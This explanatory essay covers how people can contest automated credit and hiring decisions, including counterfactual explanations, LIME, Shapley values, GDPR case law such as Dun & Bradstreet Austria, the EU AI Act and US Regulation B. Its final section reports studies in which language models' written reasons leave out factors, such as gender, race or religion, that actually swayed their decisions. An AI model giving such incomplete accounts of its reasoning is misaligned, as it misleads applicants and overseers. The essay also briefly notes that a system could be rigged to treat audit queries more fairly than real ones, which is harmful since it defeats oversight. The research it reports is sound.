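The approval may be the wrong decision. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with an example in which each applicant has a single value, x, equal to their true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve applicants whose x is above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates an applicant's chance as 2x if x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. The table compares two refused applicants with their counterfactuals.

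| | True chance | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| Counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.52 | approve | refuse |
| Second applicant | 0.80 | 0.40 | refuse | approve |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 0.52 | approve | approve |

Both applicants learn that the same change, 0.06, would have been enough, even though refusing the first was correct and refusing the second was a mistake.

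The intuition can't be right for everyone either, because any lender with a cut-off has to treat some almost identical people differently, just as it may lend to an 18-year-old but not to a 17-year-old.

The applicant who should have asked for 38 more is an extreme case. Freiesleben and colleagues picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual and used a decision tree grown without limit. The tree classified about 68% of applicants correctly, slightly worse than approving everybody, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks.

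A LIME explanation supports an even weaker conclusion. If its line slopes the wrong way and fits well enough, the model's estimate must be wrong somewhere nearby, but every decision nearby may still be correct. In the same example, the model's estimate falls between 0.5 and 0.7 although the true chance rises, but it still correctly approves everyone in that range.

We can compare an anchor with our intuition that certain facts are a sufficient reason for a decision. Suppose we are sure that anyone with large savings should get a loan, and an anchor shows that the model refuses everyone with a long repayment period. If some people have both, the model is wrong about them. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample concerns a person who meets the anchor's conditions but not those of the intuitive rule. If the person did have large savings, the rule alone would show that the refusal was wrong,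 and the anchor would add nothing.

### Three kinds of evidence for a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement between equally good models. The model a lender ends up with depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training. Imagine that the lender repeats the whole process 100 times and gets 100 models of similar quality, of which 30 would approve Ana and 70 would refuse her. If she should get the loan, 70 models are wrong about her. If she shouldn't, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about Ana. In general:

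P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

This lower limit can't exceed one half, so it never shows that an error is more likely than not. It also doesn't mean that the actual decision to refuse Ana has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusing her is correct, the 30 models that are wrong are the ones that would have approved her. The disagreement between models shows that her result depended partly on luck. That seems a better reason to have a person review her case than to reverse the decision automatically.

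The comparison models have to be drawn at random, independently of Ana's data. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that, for almost any single decision, someone free to choose the model can find an equally accurate one that reverses it, so neither Ana nor the lender should pick the models by hand. Randomly drawn models may disagree much less. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, concludes that the problem can be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests. It also mentions the option of deciding doubtful cases in the person's favour.

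*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes a conflict ratio that measures how much the models disagree about one person. It recommends making such information available to the organisations that use a system. Freiesleben and colleagues want the affected person to get it too.

Wrong data are the second kind of evidence and the easiest to use. If Ana can prove that the two missed payments belong to somebody else, the lender can correct her file, run the model again and approve her. The lender can hardly dismiss the new result as a model error, because it relies on the same model for everyone. Ana needs to see her file and have some way to test whether a correction would change the result.

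The third kind is a fact that the model didn't use but would override its result. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Ana might have a letter from her bank confirming that a technical fault had stopped both payments. Her data would be correct, since she did miss the payments, but they would now be weak evidence of whether she repays her debts.

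A lender usually has no model that takes such a letter as input, so Ana has to explain why it matters and an employee has to judge it. Freiesleben and colleagues defend this with the principle that people should base decisions on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof works for a lender that approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, but the claim can fail if the lender requires a higher probability of repayment.

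For example, suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and everyone in a group of applicants has an 85% chance. The lender approves them all and makes the wrong decision for 15% of them. New evidence then splits the group into two halves, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 75% chance. The lender now refuses the second half, although most of them would repay, and makes the wrong decision for 40% of the whole group. This is worse for the applicants but can still be better for the lender, because an 80% threshold makes sense if a bad loan costs four times as much as losing a good customer. Letting people submit the evidence themselves partly avoids this problem, since Ana will only send the lender facts that help her.

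### Which failures can a counterfactual reveal?

Freiesleben and colleagues leave out ethical objections, such as discrimination, because other researchers already discuss them widely. Huang and Grote start with discrimination, for which counterfactuals can be powerful evidence.

They imagine a job applicant called Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he had been white. The first counterfactual describes a smaller change, so standard software would select it, but the second gives him grounds for a challenge. It shows directly that race affected his own result, so he doesn't need to infer from it whether a nearby decision was correct.

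The counterfactuals that help people contest a decision therefore tend to differ from those that help with recourse. Recourse requires features that people can change, such as experience, but people can't change most of the features that employers and lenders may not use, such as race, gender and age. Huang and Grote conclude that we can't expect one counterfactual to serve both purposes.

Checking forbidden features one at a time can also miss their combined effect. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if we change only her race or only her gender, but accept her if we change both. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, which is 3 for two features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote worry about the burden of providing so many explanations. But a computer could run 1,023 tests quickly, and the lender could report only those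 that change the result. Deciding which features to check may be harder, especially since others, such as postcode, can act as proxies for the forbidden ones.

Some counterfactuals support a challenge only when the person adds other facts. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, didn't get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests, and the case led to a discrimination lawsuit. It would have helped him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he also had to show that his illness explained the result and was irrelevant to the job. Reports from earlier jobs indicated that his illness hadn't affected his work. Another applicant with the same test result might not have such reports.

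Counterfactuals can also help when a generally accurate pattern doesn't fit one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that the model would predict a low risk if he weren't vegan, likely because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case comes with too much iron. This is the kind of overruling fact that Freiesleben and colleagues have in mind. The counterfactual doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong, but it helps Yaojun see which fact to bring up if he knows enough medicine to make the connection.

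A counterfactual helps a person find an error in their data only if it happens to mention the feature that is wrong. A bank refuses a mortgage to Aisha, a third invented applicant, because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her what ratio she needed, she could calculate that hers was already low enough and notice the mistake. But the bank might send her a counterfactual about some other feature. It would be simpler to show her the records and ask whether they are right. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to see their own data.

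### Enough for a review or enough for a reversal?

The two papers seem to disagree about how useful counterfactuals are, but they also set different standards. Huang and Grote ask what evidence should trigger a review, and they consider a serious possibility of error enough. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should make the lender reverse its decision. The applicant who needed to ask for 38 more has a good claim to a review, but not yet to the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a conflict with intuition can be a starting point, but they call it a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere.

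A low standard for reviews makes sense because a mistaken review takes only some of an employee's time, while a mistaken reversal may cost the lender the whole loan. But if almost everyone near the cut-off can find a close counterfactual, the lender can't treat each one as a serious sign of error. A counterfactual that involves a forbidden feature, or changes a feature in an absurd direction, is much better evidence of error than one that is merely close.

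The papers also make different assumptions about the lender. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine one that shares the applicant's interest in finding mistakes, because it loses money when it refuses people who would have repaid. Huang and Grote assume that the lender may prefer to hide its mistakes, to avoid losing trust or facing legal claims. The difference matters a great deal for evidence from disagreeing models, which only the lender can easily produce, but less for wrong data, because Ana can prove an error with her own bank statements once she has seen her file.

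### Letting people question the model

Both papers argue that people should be able to test their own changes to the input. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a better personality test result, and then with a different race. Letting people choose the changes makes it harder for the decision-maker to offer only the explanations that suit it. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries, because people could otherwise reconstruct the model or work out private information from its answers.

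People who can make only a few queries have to choose them well. Huang and Grote compare such a person to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows everything about their own life but not which part of it matters. A doctor finds out by asking the right questions. Behm may not have realised that his illness was relevant to a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing case workers who know the model and the law and can help people choose their queries. They leave open how much it would be reasonable to spend on this.

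Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, makes a more detailed proposal, arguing that people need evidentiary rights, meaning rights to check that the system used correct data, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test the system. After a rejection, a person would have 30 days to ask for access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application. The organisation would have to run them on the version of the model that made the decision.

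Stewart gives an invented example. Maria, who is 58, applies for a job as a senior engineer. The screening software gives her a score of 0.42, and she needs 0.60. She makes one change at a time:

| Change to the application | Score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated in 2011 instead of 1991 | 0.71 | yes |
| "Michael Gordon" instead of "Maria Gonzalez" | 0.58 | no |
| "Extensive full-stack" instead of "25 years enterprise" | 0.64 | yes |
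| Newer technologies instead of older ones | 0.69 | yes |

Maria would have grounds for an appeal if a change turned her rejection into an acceptance or moved her more than 15 places in a ranking of 100 applicants (more than 5 if she was already close to the cut-off). Three changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination would also be grounds for an appeal. The employer would then have to justify the difference, and an independent person would decide whether to reverse the decision.

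This is a triggering standard like Huang and Grote's, but with numbers. The numbers are provisional, and Stewart based the limit of 15 partly on informal tests of how much scores vary by chance. Maria's results also show why somebody has to judge the reasons. An employer would find it hard to defend a score that depends on a name, but it might need people who know the newer technologies.

Stewart cites 168 legal disputes about algorithms to support the proposal. Among the disputes that had ended, people who got at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those who got none. Detailed explanations made no visible difference. In four cases, people received a detailed explanation but no further evidence, and all four challenges failed.

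As Stewart acknowledges, these figures don't show that access to evidence helps people win. Lawyers tend to avoid cases they can't prove, and people may drop a case when the evidence doesn't support it. Stewart also classified all the cases alone, and the totals differ slightly between tables. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong the case already was.

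The limit of 50 queries protects complex models better than simple ones. Stewart estimates that a person could explore less than 1% of the possibilities for a model with 10 to 50 features. But anyone who knew the form of Ana's lender's formula could work out all of its coefficients from four scores. A lender with a simple model might therefore return only approvals and refusals. Ana would learn less from her tests, but she could still see whether a correction gets her the loan.

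A company could also program its system to recognise test queries and answer them more fairly than real applications, much as carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. Stewart suggests that regulators run unannounced tests with unusual changes, and that companies keep records showing whether they process test queries differently.

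## What does the law require the person to be told?

Ana's rights depend on where she lives and how the lender reached its decision. In the European Union, they come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person state their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also lets people request the data a company holds about them and, for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

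Loan refusals often involve two companies, a credit agency that calculates the score and a lender that acts on it. In its SCHUFA judgment of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Without this ruling, the agency could argue that it hadn't made a decision, and the lender could argue that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

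### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" means. A woman, called CK in the judgment, wanted a mobile phone contract at 10 euros a month. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her credit standing too low in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

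D&B had told her that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. This is a parameter-based explanation, but it contains almost no information. Suppose a score is the average of two factors, each rated from 0 to 100. Someone with 90 for age and 10 for address scores 50, and so does someone with 10 for age and 90 for address. If they know only that both factors have the same weight, neither can tell which factor lowered their score.

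The information also seemed to be false. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, it showed that CK had very good credit standing, although the real assessment had led to her being refused.

In October 2019, a federal court ruled that D&B had broken the law by not explaining enough, or at least by not giving sufficient reasons why it couldn't. This ruling became final. But when CK asked the city authorities in Vienna to enforce it, they refused, on the ground that D&B had already met its obligation, although it had told her nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what D&B owed her. The expert's minimum was:

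- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

For Felix, this would be the points table, his three entries and their sum. The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

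The Vienna court asked the CJEU what counts as meaningful information, whether CK must be able to check its accuracy, and what happens if it contains trade secrets or other people's data.

### What the Court decided

The Court began with the word "meaningful", whose translations differ in sense between the official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The English and German words can mean both understandable and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

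The Court reasoned that the right's main purpose is to let people state their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation, but recital 71 in the regulation's preamble does. The Court relied on this recital and held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

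The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, even if the model is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could, for example, accept an explanation of how far the result would have changed with different data.

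The Court restated the question as whether CK could demand an "exhaustive explanation", but did not use the word "exhaustive" in its answer. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or rule out individual items on it.

As usual in such proceedings, the CJEU interpreted the law and left the Vienna court to decide the dispute. CK had won a final ruling in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what D&B had to tell her.

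### Trade secrets go to an authority or a judge

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would compromise a company's trade secrets. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person can see.

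In Ana's case, the lender might have to show a judge its whole formula, and the judge might let her see only part of it. The lender could not decide for itself that the formula was secret and send her nothing. The GDPR's preamble also states that a company should not withhold all information to protect its secrets.

The Vienna court had asked whether CK herself must be able to verify the explanation. The CJEU did not expressly give her that right, and said only that she can check her personal data through the ordinary right of access. If she suspects the explanation is false, she therefore depends on an authority or a court. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, so they are much better placed to check an explanation than applicants who pool theirs.

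### Which explanations would be good enough?

The Court prescribed no method and did not mention LIME or Shapley values. The table applies the Court's standard to four sentences that Ana's lender could send her.

| Sentence in the letter | True of the lender's model? | What Ana would still need |
|---|---|---|
| "With an income of 50,000 euros, you would have got the loan." (counterfactual) | Yes | The other data the lender used |
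| "Your income cost you 16 points and your missed payments 26." (Shapley values) | Yes, compared with Clara | The baseline |
| "Each missed payment costs 5 points." (model parameter) | Only for people with no income | The combined effect with income |
| "Each missed payment costs 13 points." (global surrogate) | No, it costs Ana 11 | The real effect |

A counterfactual comes closest to what the Court suggested, and it is accurate as long as the lender has tested it on the real model. But it may include only one of the features that affected the decision, while the person has to understand which data the company used. A list of the data would provide the missing information.

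A LIME explanation can be as accurate as the counterfactual or as wrong as the surrogate, depending on how well its line fits the model. Many of the lines in Patel's experiment fit poorly, and a company that presented a line like that as the principles it had "actually applied" would have a weak legal case.

The standard therefore requires fidelity to the model, although the Court set no numerical threshold. The Court held that if the actual assessment of CK differed from the result D&B had told her about, D&B would have to explain the difference. An explanation that implies good credit when the model found bad credit doesn't match the model even for the person's own data. If a company uses an approximation to tell people how different data would have changed the result, the approximation also has to match the model for that different data.

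For Ana, a short letter would probably be enough. The lender could write that it used her income of 30,000 euros and the two missed payments in its records, and that missed payments lower the score, with a larger effect at higher incomes. It could add that she scored 38 points and needed 50, and that she would have got the loan with either no missed payments or an income of 50,000 euros. The letter would reveal none of the coefficients, and it would alert her to the missed payments, which may not be hers.

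Such a letter is harder to write for a model with 100 features. The Court wants people to receive all relevant information in a concise form, but it gave no method for deciding what to leave out. The lender would choose, and could leave out whatever was most likely to lead to a challenge.

A credit agency may be unable to say what would have changed the final decision. D&B calculated CK's score, but the mobile phone operator decided whether it was high enough. Unless the operator disclosed its threshold, D&B could tell her only how different data would have changed the score.

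The Court based the right to an explanation mainly on the need to contest decisions, but the example it suggested is better suited to planning the next application. The right to see one's data may matter more for contesting a decision.

### A second European right, not yet in use

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act sets out a separate right to an explanation. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

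*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), an expert opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, details which systems are covered by the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, decide on university admission or public benefits, and price health and life insurance. The European Commission's draft of the Act did not contain this right, and the European Parliament added it in 2023.

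Article 86 goes further than the GDPR because it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. Suppose a bank employee reviews Ana's file, has the training and authority to overrule the computer, and still tends to follow it. Many lawyers thought that Article 22 of the GDPR didn't cover such cases. The SCHUFA judgment has since narrowed the gap, and Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that it removed much of the need for a separate right. They argue that Article 86 must still cover any use of a system that can substantially influence the outcome, since otherwise it would add nothing. The Act's preamble is narrower and refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output.

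In their view, a lender also can't avoid the duty by claiming that it gave a high-risk system only a minor role. But if the provider designed the system for a minor role, it may not count as high-risk, in which case the right doesn't apply.

Article 86 doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right. According to a contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc, the GDPR is therefore likely to limit the article's practical effect. The article should matter most when a person and a computer decide together. The main elements of the decision then include the employee's own reasons. The lender can't get these from LIME or Shapley values, which describe only the model.

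The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and makes the decision. It isn't obvious who the deployer would have been in CK's case, where one company ran the scoring system and another refused the contract.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the summer's amendments left this general starting date unchanged. But those amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. No system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then, as officials had explained to national governments in the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025).

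If a company starts using a high-risk system before the new date, the Act will apply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If Ana's lender introduces its model in mid-2027 and never redesigns it, it seems from this wording that she won't be able to use Article 86, though she would still have her rights under the GDPR.

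### Specific and accurate reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require an American lender that refuses an application to give its reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The duty covers only credit, so somebody refused a job or a benefit can't rely on it.

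Ana's notice might contain only the words "missed payments" and "income", because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. That is far less than the European standard requires. But if the missed payments belong to another customer, the notice could be more useful than a single counterfactual about an income of 50,000 euros, because Ana would know which records to check.

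The requirement to describe factors "actually considered" also limits the choice of method. In the divided city, Shapley values with conditional removal attributed lost points to the district, which the lender's model didn't use, so a notice that gave "place of residence" as a reason would be false. Marginal removal avoids this mistake. The explanation from conditional removal would also be wrong under the European standard, because it would misinform the person about which data the lender had used.

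In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reminded lenders that they have to explain a refusal even if they used advanced algorithms, as CU Times (2022) reported. In Circular 2023-03, which also addressed complex models, the CFPB said that lenders cannot rely on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms when none of those reasons accurately or specifically describes the real one.

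The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the law the circulars interpreted. But lenders now have less official guidance on what "specific" means for a complex model.

The Bureau has also changed Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. But one affects what an applicant can do with a reason, because the regulation no longer recognises claims based on disparate impact, where a rule harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it to. If a notice truthfully names a factor that mostly counts against one ethnic group, the applicant can still use the notice to look for evidence of deliberate discrimination, but the unequal effect alone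 no longer supports a claim under Regulation B.

### Weights in France, a warning in the UK

French public bodies must give people a different kind of explanation. The 2017 decree requires it to address the person's situation, so "equal weighting" would not be enough.

If a public body used the same formula as Ana's lender and listed her points for each part, she could check that they add up to 38. The list would explain her score more fully than a counterfactual would, but she would have to work out for herself what would have changed the decision.

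The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lets organisations use approximations such as LIME as supplementary tools but wants them to warn people that the explanation is incomplete. A lender could do this by adding one sentence to its letters. Ana would learn from that sentence that something was missing, but not whether it was a detail or the main reason for her refusal.

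## Do the methods work when a language model makes the decision?

Ana's lender reads two numbers, but a CV or a benefit claim is mostly text. An employer can give a CV to a language model, a neural network that follows written instructions, and ask whether to interview the applicant. This changes three things for anyone explaining the decision. Free text has no fixed list of features. The same CV can get a different answer the next time, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. And many employers reach the model only through its developer's interface, so they can't look inside it and they pay for every run.

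LIME and Shapley values still work in principle, because they need only inputs and outputs. But someone has to decide which pieces of text count as features and which number counts as the output.

### Words, sentences or facts?

Suppose Gita applies for a bookkeeping job by writing two sentences: "I kept the accounts of a hotel for six years. I never missed a deadline." The employer's language model scores her 70 out of 100, and we run it again with small changes to her text.

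| Change to the application | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first sentence | 30 | −40 |
| Remove the second sentence | 60 | −10 |
| Remove the word "never" | 35 | −35 |
| Replace "six years" with "two years" | 55 | −15 |

The word "never" seems to matter more than three times as much as the sentence that contains it, because removing the word turns Gita's claim into a confession, while removing the sentence only takes the claim away. Removing whole sentences avoids this problem, but the first sentence contains several facts, and we can't tell from the 40 points whether the accounts, the hotel or the six years counted. Changing one fact is more precise, but the result depends on the replacement someone chooses, and "five years" would have given a smaller difference than "two years".

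To calculate Shapley values for the two sentences, we also need the score of an empty application, say 10. The first sentence adds 50 points on its own and 40 when the second is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 45. The second adds 20 on its own and 10 when the first is already there, so its value is 15. The two values add up to 60, the full difference between the complete and empty applications, whereas the drops from removing one sentence at a time add up to only 50. LIME would fit a linear model to the same kind of data.

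Removing one piece of text at a time works worst when two passages contain the same information, because removing either one has little effect on the output. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested six small decision models by deleting the pieces of text that an explanation ranked highest and measuring how the output changed. Shapley values clearly beat one-at-a-time removal on all three measures of faithfulness.

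The unit also determines how much computation the method requires. Exact Shapley values require four versions of Gita's application if the units are its two sentences, and 32,768 if the units are its 15 words.

### When the same text gets two scores

The calculation above twice uses the score for the first sentence alone, once when we add that sentence to an empty application and once when we add the second sentence to the first. If the model returns 60 the first time and 64 the second, the shares are 45 and 13, which add up to 58 instead of 60.

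Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, prove that Shapley values are not guaranteed to add up if the model generates a new answer each time. Storing the first answer for each version of the text and reusing it restores the guarantee. It also cuts the number of runs needed for ten pieces of text from 10,240 to 1,024, but makes the model look less random than it is. Averaging several runs of each version gives steadier values, although they still may not add up exactly.

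Naudot and colleagues also describe a method that needs fewer runs because it varies only a few neighbouring pieces of the text at a time and leaves the rest in place. With ten pieces and a window of three, it takes at most 64 runs. If the last paragraph of a long letter repeats the first, the method would miss the repetition because it never removes both paragraphs together.

An explanation also depends on which output it explains. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran 210 artificial CVs through four models 20 times each. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, the average score from one of the models, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when they asked it for a simple decision, it shortlisted both versions every time. The three qualifications would therefore share 12.5 points in an explanation of the score but get no weight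 in an explanation of the decision.

Some influences on the decision lie outside the applicant's text. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to pick the better of two CVs, all four picked the stronger one significantly more often if it came second. Two picked it less than half the time if it came first. An applicant who lost because of the order couldn't learn this from a list of influential sentences in their own CV.

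### Text that nobody would write

LIME deletes words at random, which can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". The model learned from ordinary text, so its output on such fragments may reveal little about how it treats real applications. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to fill the gaps. This second model must leave all the other words unchanged, so that each version still tests a particular set of words. Half of the 20 versions are meant to preserve the original prediction and half to reverse it.

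Mihaila and colleagues tested this on 150 short texts by checking whether the explanations ranked words that people had marked as important above other words. The method scored 0.681 for the tone of film reviews and 0.598 for grammatical errors, on a scale where 0.5 is a random order and 1 is perfect. It beat ordinary LIME on all three datasets, but 0.598 isn't far above chance. The scores also measure agreement with people, not fidelity to the model. If a hiring model relied on an applicant's name, an accurate explanation would score badly on this test because people wouldn't mark the name as important.

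Tests of fidelity also have to remove words, and how they do so can change the result. In *ICE* (2026), switching between deleting words and replacing them changed measured fidelity by up to 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the explanations did worse than random ones. A fidelity figure for a text explanation therefore means little unless we know how the testers removed the words.

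### A thousand runs for one explanation

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that explaining 50 texts with LIME, using 1,000 variations of each, would cost over $100 with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. At more than $2 per text, an employer could easily afford to explain one refusal, but explaining decisions about 100,000 applicants would cost more than $200,000.

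Liu and colleagues suggest running the variations on a cheap model instead of the expensive one being explained. They first check on a sample of texts that the cheap model's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of explanations made with the expensive model. They then use the cheap model only for texts on which both models give the same answer. Across their tests, this kept over 90% of the fidelity at about 11% of the cost.

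The 90% figure is relative to how well direct explanations fit the expensive model, so if those fit poorly, explanations from the cheaper model may fit even worse. Two models can also make the same decision for different reasons, as Bordt and colleagues found with ordinary black-box models. An employer using this method would explain a refusal by describing a model that didn't make it, which is hard to reconcile with the European duty to explain the procedure actually applied.

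Another way to save money is to train a substitute once and use it for every later explanation. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) reports more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP, but a substitute that reproduces those methods' results will also reproduce their mistakes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains its substitute on a model's past prompts and answers to learn which sentences tend to go together. The substitute then picks out the influential sentences in a new prompt without further paid runs, but it doesn't test whether changing those sentences would change the real model's answer.

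### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can also write its own explanation, as a letter that anyone can read, with almost no extra work. But the letter is another output of the model, and we can compare it with how the decision changes when we change the facts.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older person, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

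To turn this comparison into a score, Matton and colleagues first measure how much changing a fact shifts the model's answers:

influence = Σ q(y) · ln[q(y) / p(y)], over all answers y

Here p(y) is how often the model gives answer y to the original question, and q(y) is how often it gives that answer after the change. If there are several altered versions, the researchers average over them. For the nurses, the influence of gender is 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.74) + 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.26), or about 0.42. It would be zero if the swap had made no difference. The researchers then count how often the explanations present each fact as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this count and the influence across all the facts in a question. It is 1 if the explanations cite facts exactly in line with their influence.

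| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The ranking is uncertain because there were only 30 questions of each kind. Explanations can also be harmful despite a high score. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the questions about social bias, yet its explanations hid such bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

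These models date from 2024 or earlier, but later ones have the same problem. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models released in 2025 on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They used a language model to suggest facts that might matter and to write two versions of each application that differed in one of them. They counted a fact as a hidden influence if it met two conditions:

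- Significantly more decisions flipped in one direction than in the other.
- The model cited the fact as a reason in at most 30% of its responses in those flipped cases.

In the hiring test, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people, usually by 3 to 5 percentage points. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but when the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as too high in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A refused applicant who read the first explanation might spend a year paying off debts that the model had accepted in the other version.

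Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related fact in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Arcuschin and colleagues counted a fact as mentioned even when a model called it irrelevant, so some of Grok's mentions could be denials of a real influence.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

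Written reasons can still help an applicant find a factual mistake. If a rejection letter says that Gita has no accounting experience, she can point to the first sentence of her application. Language models do misread applications. When Roy and colleagues deleted required qualifications and asked the models to mark what was missing, the share of deletions the models noticed ranged from 26% to 87%.

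### The same CV with another name

Researchers can test the influence of race or gender by changing the name on a CV, but the result depends on the instructions given to the model. In simple tests, Karvonen and Marks found that telling models not to discriminate kept bias close to zero. When they added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of women and Black applicants. An employer therefore has to run the test with the instructions it uses for hiring.

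The direction can also change with the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates on average, by between 1% and 2.8%.

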